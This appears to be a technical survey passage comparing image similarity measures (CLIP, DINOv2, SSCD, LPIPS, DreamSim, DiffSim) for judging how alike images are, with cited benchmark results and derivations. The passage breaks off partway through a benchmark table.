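Unrelated photographs usually have a CLIP cosine similarity well above 0. Liang and colleagues used CLIP's image network to compare all pairs among 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The average similarity was 0.47, and the lowest was 0.05. The embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone.

The cone exists before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average similarity was 0.99, because layers with non-linear activation functions tend to reduce the angles between vectors. Training can leave some of this effect in place, because the loss stays the same if all image embeddings share a component that adds about the same amount to every image-to-text similarity. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such components with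 sparse autoencoders. A few strong features that were active only for images behaved like a constant offset. Removing the features specific to images or to text nearly closed the modality gap without harming retrieval.

The baseline similarity also varies from image to image. If m is the mean of all the image embeddings, the average similarity of image x to the others is x · m, and the average over all pairs is ‖m‖². Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, call an image's average similarity its conformity and show that the cosine between the image's embedding and the mean vector predicts it accurately. Images near the mean are therefore fairly similar to other images in general. If street scenes lie nearer the mean than koalas do, a unit that responds to street scenes will look more coherent than a koala unit, even if both are equally selective.

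Subtracting the mean removes the shared component. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), this lowered the average similarity between COCO images from about 0.3 to zero. That starting value differs from Liang and colleagues' 0.47 although both used COCO, presumably because of the CLIP version or the layer. For two images of average conformity, subtracting the mean turns a similarity s into

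(s − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the average for unrelated images. A raw similarity of 0.6 becomes 0.25 if b is 0.47, and 0.43 if b is 0.3. In a collection where b is 0.7, two images with a similarity of 0.6 are less alike than a random pair. The near-identical pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* are not just a product of a high baseline, however, since with b at 0.47 a similarity of 0.95 still becomes 0.91.

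### Can a loss without image pairs produce good image distances?

CLIP's loss never compares two images. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati et al., 2025) argues that this makes image-to-image similarities unreliable. If two images each have a similarity of 0.3 to the same caption, both are about 73 degrees from it, but they could be on the same side of it or on opposite sides, so their similarity to each other could be anything from −0.82 to 1. Mistretta and colleagues optimised a made-up word for each query image until its text embedding came close to the image's embedding, then used the text embedding to search for similar images. This improved retrieval across more than fifteen datasets.

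*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) replies that training compares each image with many captions. Suppose two captions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). An image with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to them can only be at (0.6, 0.8). In d dimensions, d captions fix the position of every image, provided that none of their embeddings is a linear combination of the others. The similarities between images then follow from those between images and captions.

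The algebra is correct, but it assumes that captions spread out in every direction. Dhimoïla and colleagues' image-only features, which respond to things like poor cropping, lie mostly at right angles to the features shared with text. Matching images to captions only weakly constrains an image's position along these directions, but differences along them still count towards the distance between two images.

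Herzog and Wang's experiments are more persuasive. The two kept only the directions in which embeddings of phrases like "a photo of a dog" vary most, and compared images within that smaller space. For CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised the average retrieval precision over 13 datasets from 41.6 to 49.0, while the made-up words gave 42.9. This suggests that the words had helped by reducing each image to its main subject. The reduction made results worse by 2.3 points for finding driving scenes with the same weather, and by 1.0 point for finding those with the same time of day.

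An ordinary CLIP distance therefore depends on a picture's setting, lighting and style as well as its subject. This makes it harder to tell whether a unit responds to koalas in general, but we couldn't detect a unit that responds to dusk using a distance based only on the subject.

### DINOv2 as an alternative

DINOv2, the usual alternative, learns from images alone, so its embeddings can preserve details that captions never mention, such as orientation or texture. During training, one network receives part of an image and learns to reproduce the output of a slowly updated copy that receives a different part. Researchers compute the distance as they do for CLIP, from the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and some use both encoders to judge sparse autoencoder features.

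DINOv2 did better than CLIP at classifying images from a few examples, but worse at finding animals of the same species. Herzog and Wang used one image to search a collection of cat and dog images for others of the same species. CLIP reached a precision of 87.1, DINOv2 81.8 and its larger successor DINOv3 84.3. In the classification test, which compared each image to the average of a few examples, DINOv2 scored 59.6% and CLIP 43.4% with one example per class. With sixteen, DINOv2 scored 78.2% and CLIP 73.5%, but SigLIP, which also learned only from image-text pairs, reached 82.5%. These models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions.

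DINOv3 was better than CLIP ViT-L/14 at finding photographs of the same landmark, with a precision of 91.4 versus 57.1 on Oxford landmarks and 93.5 versus 77.8 on Paris landmarks. This suggests that DINOv3 keeps more of what distinguishes one building from another. DINOv3 also led by 82.3 to 47.2 at matching pets of the same breed, so its advantage extends beyond individual objects.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* cannot show which encoder is better overall, because its initial set contains only image pairs that CLIP places together and DINOv2 separates. It does not report the reverse search, which might reveal differences that DINOv2 misses.

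### Distances from robust CLIP encoders

Like LPIPS, CLIP distances are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Croce and colleagues tested them on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people saw a synthetic image and chose the more similar of two variants. The variants differ in properties such as pose, perspective, colour and number of items. CLIP ViT-B/32 agreed with people in 85.1% of cases. After an attack that changed each colour value in the reference image by at most 4/255, agreement fell to zero.

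The remedy they studied, called FARE, fine-tunes the encoder on ImageNet images without using labels or human judgements. For each image, it searches for the small perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image, then adjusts the network to bring it back. Robust training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary images, but here it made the distances agree better with people, on both NIGHTS and the patches of BAPPS:

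| Encoder | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, robust | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 69.1 | 74.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 68.2 | 74.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 74.4 |

On BAPPS, the robust ViT-B/32 scores higher than the AlexNet version of LPIPS (69.8), although it never trained on BAPPS judgements. Under the same attack as before, it still agreed with people in 71.8% of the NIGHTS cases. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS removes much of its advantage over the standard ViT-B/32 on ordinary images, bringing the standard model to 94.8 and the robust one to 95.3. On BAPPS, the robust model still leads after that fine-tuning, by 75.1 to 72.2.

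Croce and colleagues also started from a grey image and optimised its pixels to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of a chosen photograph. The result was noise with standard CLIP, but a recognisable version of the photograph's content with robust CLIP. A standard CLIP distance can therefore be small between a photograph and an image that looks like noise. This is a particular risk for feature visualisations, which are also produced by optimisation.

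Robust training is less likely to help with the near-identical pairs. FARE pulls embeddings towards those of the original CLIP, so if the original placed a left-facing and a right-facing dog close together, nothing in the training directly pushes them apart.

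## How does SSCD decide that two images are copies?

Like CLIP, SSCD gives each image one embedding and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. But SSCD was trained to place edited versions of the same picture close together and all other images apart, even two different photographs of the same koala.

### The definition of a copy

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSCD, which was developed at Meta AI for content moderation. Once a moderator has judged a picture harmful, a platform can search for other uploads of it and handle them automatically, even if users have cropped the picture or shared a screenshot of it.

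Under SSCD's definition, two images are copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image, so a second photograph of the same object does not count. Looser definitions also count neighbouring video frames as copies. Instance matching, a related task, counts any two views of the same three-dimensional object as a match.

The categories used in copy detection conflict with those that ordinary image classifiers learn. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Image Copy Detection* notes that two images of the same object share a class in ImageNet but belong to different classes in copy detection, where each source image is its own category.

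Whether two images are copies depends on their history, which cannot always be determined from their pixels, so SSCD can only estimate it from their appearance. SSCD computes a similarity score, and users choose a threshold above which they treat two images as copies. Researchers do the same when looking for training images that a generator has memorised.

### Training on altered versions of one image

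SSCD builds on SimCLR, a method for learning from images without labels. Each training step takes 4,096 images and makes two randomly altered versions of each. The network has to recognise which versions share a source. For version i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ_ij = −log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ]

Here z_i is the embedding of version i, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all other versions in the batch. CLIP uses the same type of loss, with a caption in place of the second version of the image. The temperature τ is 0.05, half of SimCLR's usual value.

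Suppose an altered koala photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to the other version of the same photograph, 0.7 to a different koala and 0.1 to a car. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16, 14 and 2, so the other version gets a probability of about 0.88, the different koala 0.12 and the car less than one in a million. The car contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training can reduce the loss mainly by bringing the two versions closer together and moving the different koala away.

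When SSCD trains on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, each image in a batch of 4,096 shares its class with about four others. The loss treats all of these same-class images as non-matches.

The basic alterations are horizontal flips, random crops, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blur. Pizzi and colleagues added a stronger blur (applied 50% of the time), rotation and overlaid text (10% each), and emoji and JPEG compression (20% each). Training provides no other information about which images match, so these alterations determine which differences SSCD learns to ignore. These differences include mirroring, although a unit's response may depend on an image's orientation.

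The last two alterations combine images, to imitate a picture pasted into a collage. One blends two images pixel by pixel, and the other pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Each is used 2.5% of the time. A combined image counts as a match for versions of both its sources. The loss compares each match only with the non-matches, so similarity to one source isn't penalized for similarity to the other.

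### Pushing nearest neighbours apart

A second term in the loss spreads the embeddings out. For each image, it finds the closest embedding that comes from a different source and penalises small distances:

L_KoLeo = −(1/N) Σ_i log ( min_{j∉P̂_i} ‖z_i − z_j‖ )

P̂_i contains image i and its matches, so the minimum covers only non-matches. The name refers to Kozachenko and Leonenko, whose estimator measures the entropy of a set of points (roughly, how evenly they fill a space) from the distances between nearest neighbours.

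The logarithm makes the term act mostly on close pairs. Moving an image's neighbour from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the image's penalty by 0.69, while moving it from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the penalty by only 0.10. The term therefore pushes lookalikes away much more strongly than unrelated images that are already far away.

The full loss is the matching loss plus λ times the entropy term, with λ normally set to 30. With λ above 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the embeddings evenly without keeping copies together, which made the embeddings useless.

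With the entropy term, the embeddings used all 512 of their dimensions, compared with about 256 without it, and the variance in the strongest direction was only 6.6 times that in the weakest. This spread affects the baseline similarity between unrelated images, which would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.04 if embeddings were spread perfectly evenly over 512 dimensions. Real SSCD embeddings are less evenly spread, but they do not form a narrow cone as CLIP's do.

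### From an image to a similarity

The standard version of SSCD uses a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and computes the similarity in four steps.

1. *Pooling.* The network's last layer produces a grid of activations, and SSCD reduces each channel to one number by generalised mean (GeM) pooling. For activations x_1 to x_n, this is ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p). With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. SSCD uses p = 3.
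2. *Projection.* A learned matrix turns the 2,048 pooled numbers into 512, which are then scaled to length 1.
3. *Whitening.* A fixed transformation, computed from a separate set of images, gives all directions about equal variance. The result is again scaled to length 1.
4. *Comparison.* The similarity is the cosine between the two vectors.

GeM pooling gives extra weight to strong local responses. If a channel has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 2 at four positions, average pooling gives 0.5, but GeM with p = 3 gives 1.26. If the activation is 0.5 at every position, both methods give 0.5. Pooling also discards position, so SSCD, unlike LPIPS, does not require the same content to appear in the same place.

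SimCLR uses a small network instead of the matrix in the second step, and discards it after training to keep information that might be useful for other tasks. SSCD keeps its projection because SSCD is used for the same task it was trained on. The 512 projected numbers gave better results than the 2,048 pooled ones.

An optional fifth step corrects for images that resemble many others. It takes the query's average similarity to its closest matches in a background collection, usually the top three, and subtracts that average from the similarity between the two images. A similarity of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if those matches average 0.1, but 0.1 if they average 0.5. The correction depends on which image is the query, so swapping the two images can change the result. A database search has a natural query, but a comparison between two top-activating images does not.

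Not everyone who reports SSCD similarities follows all these steps. *Institutional Books* (2026), which removed duplicate illustrations from scanned books, describes scaling the embeddings to length 1 but doesn't mention whitening. Similarities computed with different steps may need different thresholds.

### Results on DISC2021

The main test is DISC2021, the dataset for the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. It has 1 million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are true copies of a reference. According to Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images*, both people and software edited the copies. The other 40,000 queries have no match, to reflect real platforms, where most uploads match nothing in the database.

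Its measure, micro average precision (µAP), ranks the candidate pairs from all queries in a single list, from most to least similar. For each true copy, it calculates the fraction of pairs up to and including that position that are correct, then averages these fractions over all true copies. A method can find the right reference for every query and still score poorly if a similarity of 0.6 indicates a copy for one query but a coincidental resemblance for another.

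Pizzi and colleagues reported these results, as percentages:

| Method | Training images | µAP | µAP with background correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| Multigrain | ImageNet, with labels | 20.5 | 41.7 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| SSCD, blur only | ImageNet | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| SSCD, all alterations | ImageNet | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| SSCD, all alterations | DISC2021 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
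| SSCD, larger network | DISC2021 | 63.7 | 75.3 |

"Blur only" means the basic alterations with stronger blur. Training on DISC2021's separate training set of 1 million images instead of ImageNet added 4.7 points before the correction.

SSCD's first result was correct for about 78% of the copies, compared with 39% for SimCLR. In only 0.3% of cases was SimCLR right and SSCD wrong. SimCLR's wrong matches often shared a texture with the query, such as grass, or a kind of distortion, such as blur.

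### What the entropy term gives up

The entropy term also made the embeddings less informative about categories. In a preliminary experiment, Pizzi and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with different values of λ, then measured copy detection on DISC2021 and a linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet classes. As λ increased, copy detection improved significantly and classification accuracy fell.

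A later experiment, using nearly the final SSCD design, measured the gain in copy detection:

| λ | µAP | Correct image ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 38.0 | 62.9 |
| 10 | 45.3 | 67.7 |
| 30 | 50.4 | 69.8 |

More consistent similarities across queries could explain the rise in µAP, but not the rise in the last column, which depends only on the order of results within each query. Pizzi and colleagues argue that classification and copy detection need different arrangements of the embeddings. A classifier benefits when images of koalas form a dense cluster with empty space around it, while a copy detector should keep even similar koala images far apart.

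This is direct evidence that SSCD's training trades category information for copy detection, though some category information clearly remains. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used SSCD to remove near-duplicates from a large dataset for training image generators. They inspected images alongside their nearest neighbours and found that pairs with similarities too low to be copies often showed the same scene, theme or kind of object. However, the nearest neighbour among more than 100 million images is an unusually close match, and two ordinary koala photographs could still have a similarity close to the baseline. A low SSCD similarity between two units' images is therefore very weak evidence that the units respond to different concepts.

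### Later copy detectors

The Image Similarity Challenge produced several competitors to SSCD. Yokoo (2021) won the track in which each image gets a single vector of 256 numbers, using the method described in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*. The method compares each training image with a large store of earlier embeddings, and afterwards adjusts each embedding to separate it from similar images that are known not to match. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) reports that success depended in large part on realistic alterations, training that treats each image as its own category, and some form of score correction. It also reports that comparing regions of images worked significantly better than comparing whole-image vectors.

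*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) introduces CopyNCE, which keeps the matching loss and the entropy term but adds training on image regions. The method records where every pixel goes during an edit, then trains the network to match each small patch of the copy with the patches it came from, in proportion to their overlap.

On DISC2021, CopyNCE reached a µAP of 70.5, against 61.5 for SSCD. With score correction, which makes similarities comparable across queries, the two were almost equal, at 72.6 and 72.5. CopyNCE still found more of the copies at 90% precision, with 68.4% against 63.1% for SSCD with correction, and 63.6% against 38.3% without it. Since uncorrected SSCD missed more than half of the copies at that precision, a similarity below the threshold does not show that two images have different sources.

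Lu and colleagues also trained a version that takes both images at once and judges whether one is a copy of the other. It reached 83.5, or 88.7 with larger images and several crops, but it has to process every pair separately and produces no embedding to reuse.

*Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024) makes detectors smaller by training a small network to reproduce the relationships between images in a larger network. With vectors of 64, 128 and 256 numbers, the small network's µAP was 5.0, 4.9 and 5.9 points higher than the paper's baseline, respectively.

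### Performance on other kinds of image

DISC2021 probably exaggerates the advantage of specialised copy detectors, because its edits resemble those the detectors were trained on. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared methods on a sample of DISC2021 with 25,000 references and on edited product photographs with 98,985. In the table, "detected" means that a method ranked the right image first, with a similarity above a threshold set to allow about one false match in 10 million comparisons.

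| Method | DISC2021 sample, µAP | Products, µAP | Products, right image first (%) | Products, detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo's challenge winner | 91.7 | 81.5 | 91.9 | 75.5 |
| SSCD (ResNet-50) | 79.5 | 76.3 | 92.9 | 71.2 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 44.4 | 70.3 | 87.7 | 61.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.4 | 65.7 | 86.4 | 35.6 |

SSCD led DINOv2 by 35 points on the DISC2021 sample but by only 6 on products. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, ranked the right product first almost as often as DINOv2 did, but detected far fewer products at the strict threshold. Its embeddings can be used to find most copies, but a true copy often scores no higher in similarity than a coincidental match.

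*Institutional Books* found a similar gap on 376 greyscale images that included 70 groups of near-duplicates. At the best threshold for each model, SSCD found 82% of the duplicates with a precision of 0.93, OpenCLIP found 76% with a precision of 0.72, and the original CLIP found 58% with a precision of 0.75. The test is small and used the same images to choose the thresholds, but these differences are large. The best thresholds were 0.83 for SSCD and 0.96 for CLIP, so a similarity of 0.9 would count as a copy with SSCD but not with CLIP.

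All the detectors missed many copies when the copied picture filled only part of the image, because one vector has to represent everything in the frame. The best detector found only 58% of pictures pasted at half size onto another photograph and 18% of those inside a screenshot.

### Mistaking other images for copies

Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD may identify separate photographs of the same scene, such as a landmark, as copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 other photographs of products in their database. SSCD wrongly matched 0.7% of them. This was the highest rate of any method they tested, but it amounts to only about seven images.

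This may be an underestimate. Before the test, the researchers set aside 54 of these photographs as probable recoloured versions of the registered picture. One of the three criteria for setting a photograph aside was an SSCD similarity of 0.80, so the main test would have excluded any separate photograph that SSCD rated that highly. SSCD matched 139 of 216 queries made from the 54. If they really are recoloured versions, those matches are correct under the definition, although a shop might want to distinguish a red phone case from a blue one.

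SSCD makes clearer errors on pictures built from templates. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues treated images with a similarity of at least 0.75 as duplicates, a threshold that SSCD's developers recommend for 90% precision on DISC2021. This removed 5.22 million images. Manual checks of sampled pairs above the threshold consistently found near-duplicates, but two bar charts with different titles and unrelated data had a similarity of 0.92, and two quotations printed beside the same portrait had a similarity of 0.91. Aubin and colleagues do not estimate how common such cases are.

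The quotation pictures share a portrait, so apart from the words they may well come from one source, and SSCD's training includes overlaid text so that it will ignore such changes. Matching them is arguably right under the definition of a copy, but it is a problem for MONET, which needs varied text to teach a generator to write. The bar charts share only a design, but the labels that distinguish them have little effect on their similarity because SSCD is somewhat insensitive to text even when its training alterations don't include any.

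*Institutional Books* found the same weakness on a larger scale. Its two largest groups of supposed duplicates were 824,599 decorative items and 418,436 barcodes. The grouping method may be part of the reason, because it puts images A and C together if both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other.

High SSCD similarities among a unit's top-activating images therefore don't always mean that the dataset contains duplicates. If a unit responds to bar charts or barcodes, its top images can all come from different sources, and SSCD can still score them as copies. CLIP has nearly the opposite weakness, being too sensitive to text.

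## On which pairs of images do the distances disagree, and which matches human judgement?

For many pairs of images, the design and training of LPIPS, CLIP and SSCD are enough to predict whether each distance will be small or large. The table gives predictions for six pairs, with SSCD stated as a distance (1 minus its similarity). "Small" means well below the measure's baseline, and "large" means near or above it. Predictions marked "derived" come from a measure's design or training, and those marked "measured" have at least partial experimental support.

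| Pair | LPIPS | CLIP distance | SSCD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph and its mirror image | Large (derived; one pair measured) | Very small (derived) | Small (derived; one measured pair disagrees) |
| A photograph and a cropped copy with text over it | Large (derived) | Moderate (measured) | Small (measured) |
| Photographs of two different koalas | Large (derived) | Small (measured for cats and dogs) | Large (derived) |
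| Two different objects in the same layout | Small (derived) | Large (derived) | Large (derived), except for some templates (measured) |
| Two crops of one texture | Large (measured) | Small (derived) | Small if they come from one photograph (derived) |
| A photograph and a sketch of the same object | Large (measured) | Moderate (measured) | Large (derived) |

LPIPS and CLIP distance should rank some pairs of images in opposite orders. For example, one pair might show a lemon and a tennis ball, each in the middle of a white table, and another might show two koalas in different trees. LPIPS should put the lemon and the ball closer, because it compares white with white over most of the table pictures but fur with leaves over much of the koala pictures. CLIP distance should put the koalas closer, because the captions CLIP was trained on name the animal. SSCD should give both pairs a large distance,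 since neither pair has a common source image.

Mirroring an asymmetrical photograph moves almost everything in it, which should raise LPIPS. It should affect CLIP less, because few captions mention direction, and SSCD less, because its training treats a mirrored copy as a match. The direct evidence comes from a single pair in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026), a training image and a generated image that resembled it. Mirroring only the generated image raised LPIPS from 0.233 to 0.373, but it also lowered SSCD similarity from 0.680 to 0.404. Turning the generated image upside down instead, a flip not used in SSCD's training, lowered the similarity less, to 0.464. SSCD may be more sensitive to mirroring than its training suggests, but one pair is not enough to establish this, and the two images already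 differed before the flip.

LPIPS compares features at matching positions, so it handles a cropped copy enlarged to the original's size poorly, because the content has moved. SSCD was trained on edits like cropping and added text. CLIP separates such copies less clearly from images that are similar by coincidence, and adding text to a copy probably increases its CLIP distance from the original.

For textures, the correct SSCD value depends on whether the images came from the same photograph. Two random crops of one gravel photograph count as a match in SSCD's training even if they share no stones, while crops from two photographs of the same gravel path count as a non-match, although they may look just as similar.

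Sketches show how much each measure depends on colour. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used sketches to search for photographs of the same object. LPIPS and DINO tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds, while OpenCLIP more often returned the right object. The closest SSCD's training comes to sketches is greyscale conversion, so SSCD would probably fail to match a photograph even with a drawing traced from it.

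### How people judged the NIGHTS images

None of this shows which distance is closest to human judgement. Each comparison in BAPPS, the dataset used to develop LPIPS, involves only distorted versions of a single image patch. Fu and colleagues therefore built NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity), which covers differences larger than distortions but smaller than a change of category.

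The image generator Stable Diffusion received prompts consisting of "An image of a" and a category name from ImageNet or one of five other datasets. It produced a reference image and two variants for each prompt. The three images show the same kind of thing but differ in properties such as pose and colour.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the variant more similar to the reference. The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and ran ten rounds, dropping a triplet when a worker disagreed with the earlier choices. This left 20,019 triplets, each with about seven unanimous votes. To check attention, the researchers added triplets in which one variant was the reference itself. They discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of workers who failed at least one check.

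Because of this filter, NIGHTS consists mostly of comparisons that people find clear, and a perfect measure would score 100%. If nine in ten people prefer one variant, the probability that seven random voters agree unanimously is about 0.48, compared with about 0.016 if opinion is evenly split. BAPPS also includes comparisons on which people disagreed, so percentages from the two datasets are not comparable.

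A second test, as in the BAPPS study, asked people whether briefly shown images were identical. Measures that agreed with people on one test tended to agree with them on the other.

### How DreamSim works and how well it agrees with people

DreamSim joins the embeddings from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP into one vector per image and takes the cosine distance between vectors. Fu and colleagues adjusted the three networks to reproduce the workers' choices, training additions equal to about 0.67% of their parameters. If d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the reference to the two variants, the loss is

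L = max(0, 0.05 − ȳ(d₀ − d₁))

where ȳ is 1 if people chose variant 1 and −1 if they chose variant 0. Suppose people chose variant 1. Distances of 0.40 and 0.30 give a loss of zero, because the gap exceeds 0.05. Distances of 0.32 and 0.30 give a loss of 0.03, so training widens the gap. The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, which means that a single DreamSim value needs a baseline like any other.

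On triplets kept out of training, the measures agreed with people as follows:

| Measure | Agreement on NIGHTS (%) |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 70.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.1 |
| DISTS | 86.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 87.6 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.1 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP joined, without tuning | 90.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, tuned on NIGHTS | 93.9 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 |

Random guessing gives 50%. DISTS also uses an older convolutional classifier, but it compares texture statistics as well as structure and scores 15 points higher than LPIPS. The age of AlexNet is therefore probably not the whole reason for LPIPS's low score. A more plausible cause is that LPIPS compares images position by position, while the variants differ in pose and viewpoint.

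CLIP improved by almost 11 points after tuning, although the adjustments were small. The network apparently already contained much of the information that people use, but the ordinary CLIP distance gave it too little weight.

This test favours DreamSim, because the test images come from the same generator and passed the same filter as its training images. DreamSim's results were more modest in a test on other images, where people saw a query image and one search result from each of five measures, and picked the result most similar to the query. For ImageNet-R, a collection of sketches, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet categories, they picked DreamSim's result 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%. For COCO photographs, DreamSim led again with 33.6%, but DINO came second. In both cases, people preferred another measure's result about two times in three.

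### Which attributes drive each measure

To find out what the measures respond to, Fu and colleagues compared them with simple formulas on 10,000 random COCO triplets. One formula compares colours, another compares the share of the image covered by each kind of object, and a third compares the share covered by each kind of background, such as grass or sky. The table gives the percentage of triplets in which a measure and a formula picked the same image, with 50% expected by chance.

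| Formula | LPIPS | OpenCLIP | DINO | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, whole image | 65.3 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Colour, foreground | 60.5 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 58.3 |
| Colour, background | 64.7 | 55.5 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| Area of each kind of object | 53.8 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Area of each kind of background | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 59.5 |

LPIPS depends on colour more than the other measures do, especially in the background, and is barely above chance for objects. OpenCLIP depends on colour the least. It also does poorly on object area, perhaps because captions name objects without giving their size. All the percentages are fairly low, so no single formula explains much of any measure's behaviour.

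Fu and colleagues conclude that DreamSim focuses heavily on foreground objects, but its lead over DINO in the object row is only 0.4 points. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which replacing the foreground of NIGHTS images with noise changed more of DreamSim's choices between variants than replacing the background did.

Mirroring the reference image changed fewer of these choices than removing colour, shading or structure did. In the single pair that Chen and colleagues tested, however, mirroring lowered DreamSim similarity from 0.857 to 0.524, more than any of the nine other changes they tried. Both results can hold because mirroring can move the reference away from both variants by a similar amount, which changes the distances a lot but not their order. Mirroring may therefore make DreamSim's raw values misleading without changing its rankings.

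### Five measures on the same candidate copies

Chen and colleagues also compared one generated image with five training images it might have copied. They used LPIPS, SSIM, SSCD, DreamSim and ORB, an older method that matches distinctive points such as corners. The best match has the lowest LPIPS value, because LPIPS is a distance, but the highest value on the other four measures.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | Best match |
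|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.349 | 0.503 | 0.447 | 0.342 | 0.355 | D |
| ORB | 0.174 | 0.136 | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.135 | D |
| SSIM | 0.486 | 0.510 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.631 | E |
| SSCD | 0.386 | 0.342 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.239 | A |
| DreamSim | 0.755 | 0.646 | 0.732 | 0.681 | 0.697 | A |

SSIM ranked candidate A last, while SSCD and DreamSim ranked it first. LPIPS ranked D ahead of A by only 0.007, so its disagreement with SSCD about the best match is slight. LPIPS and SSCD disagree more about B, which LPIPS ranked last and SSCD ranked third.

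Chen and colleagues regard A as the most faithful match, and their proposed detector, which combines CLIP with two other networks, also ranks it first. But they report no human ranking of the five candidates. SSCD's highest similarity for any of the five is 0.386, far below the recommended threshold of 0.75, so none would count as a copy. A's DreamSim score of 0.755 is on a different scale from SSCD's.

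This single query shows that the distances can disagree, but not how often they do. It also leaves out CLIP distance as a separate measure. The tests of altered images have the same limitation, but they qualify the idea that layout matters most to LPIPS. Adding Gaussian noise leaves everything in the generated image in place, yet it raised LPIPS to 0.444, compared with 0.373 for mirroring, which moves the image's contents.

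### Two crops of one texture

*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* makes a much larger comparison. It uses random crops from nine textures, including grass, pebbles and glitter, and imitations of those textures made with three methods. For each texture, it averages every measure over 10,000 pairs of real crops and, for each method, 10,000 pairs of a real crop and an imitation. People should see the pairs of real crops as most alike.

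DreamSim gave the real crops the smallest average distance for seven of the nine textures, DISTS for four and LPIPS for none. For grass, pairs of real crops had an average DreamSim distance of 0.198, while the imitations were 0.268 to 0.294 from a real crop. LPIPS gave 0.288 for the real crops and 0.272 to 0.284 for the imitations. These LPIPS differences are smaller than the standard deviation among individual pairs, about 0.02, so LPIPS hardly separates real grass from imitation.

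LPIPS distances depended far more on the type of texture. Two real crops of cloth were 0.130 apart on average, while two real crops of pebbles were 0.436 apart. A unit that responds to pebbles could therefore look much less coherent under LPIPS than one that responds to cloth, even if each responds to only one texture.

Nobody asked people to judge these pairs. DreamSim failed on flowers and glitter, where the best imitations were closer than the real crops by only 0.009 and 0.003, and people might find those imitations just as convincing. The failure of LPIPS on all nine textures is harder to explain this way.

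### Seven benchmarks, several rankings

In *DiffSim*, Song, Liu and Shou (2024) tested LPIPS, CLIP and DINOv2 on seven benchmarks with different definitions of similarity. They also introduced a measure of the same name, which uses features from inside Stable Diffusion. DiffSim adds noise to both images, as the generator requires, and then aligns them with the network's attention mechanism, so unlike LPIPS it can match an object that has moved. For each position in one image, attention combines features from the positions in the other image that resemble it most. DiffSim compares the result with the features that attention combines for the same position from its own image, then repeats the process in the other direction and averages the two scores.

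In each test, a measure has to pick which of two candidates is more similar to a reference. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

| Benchmark | Basis for the correct answer | LPIPS | CLIP | DINOv2 | DiffSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | People's choices | 71.1 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| Dreambench++ | Ratings by GPT models aligned with people | 62.3 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| CUTE | Same object in different conditions | 63.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
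| IP | Closeness to a character's original image | 84.0 | 91.7 | 85.4 | 91.8 |
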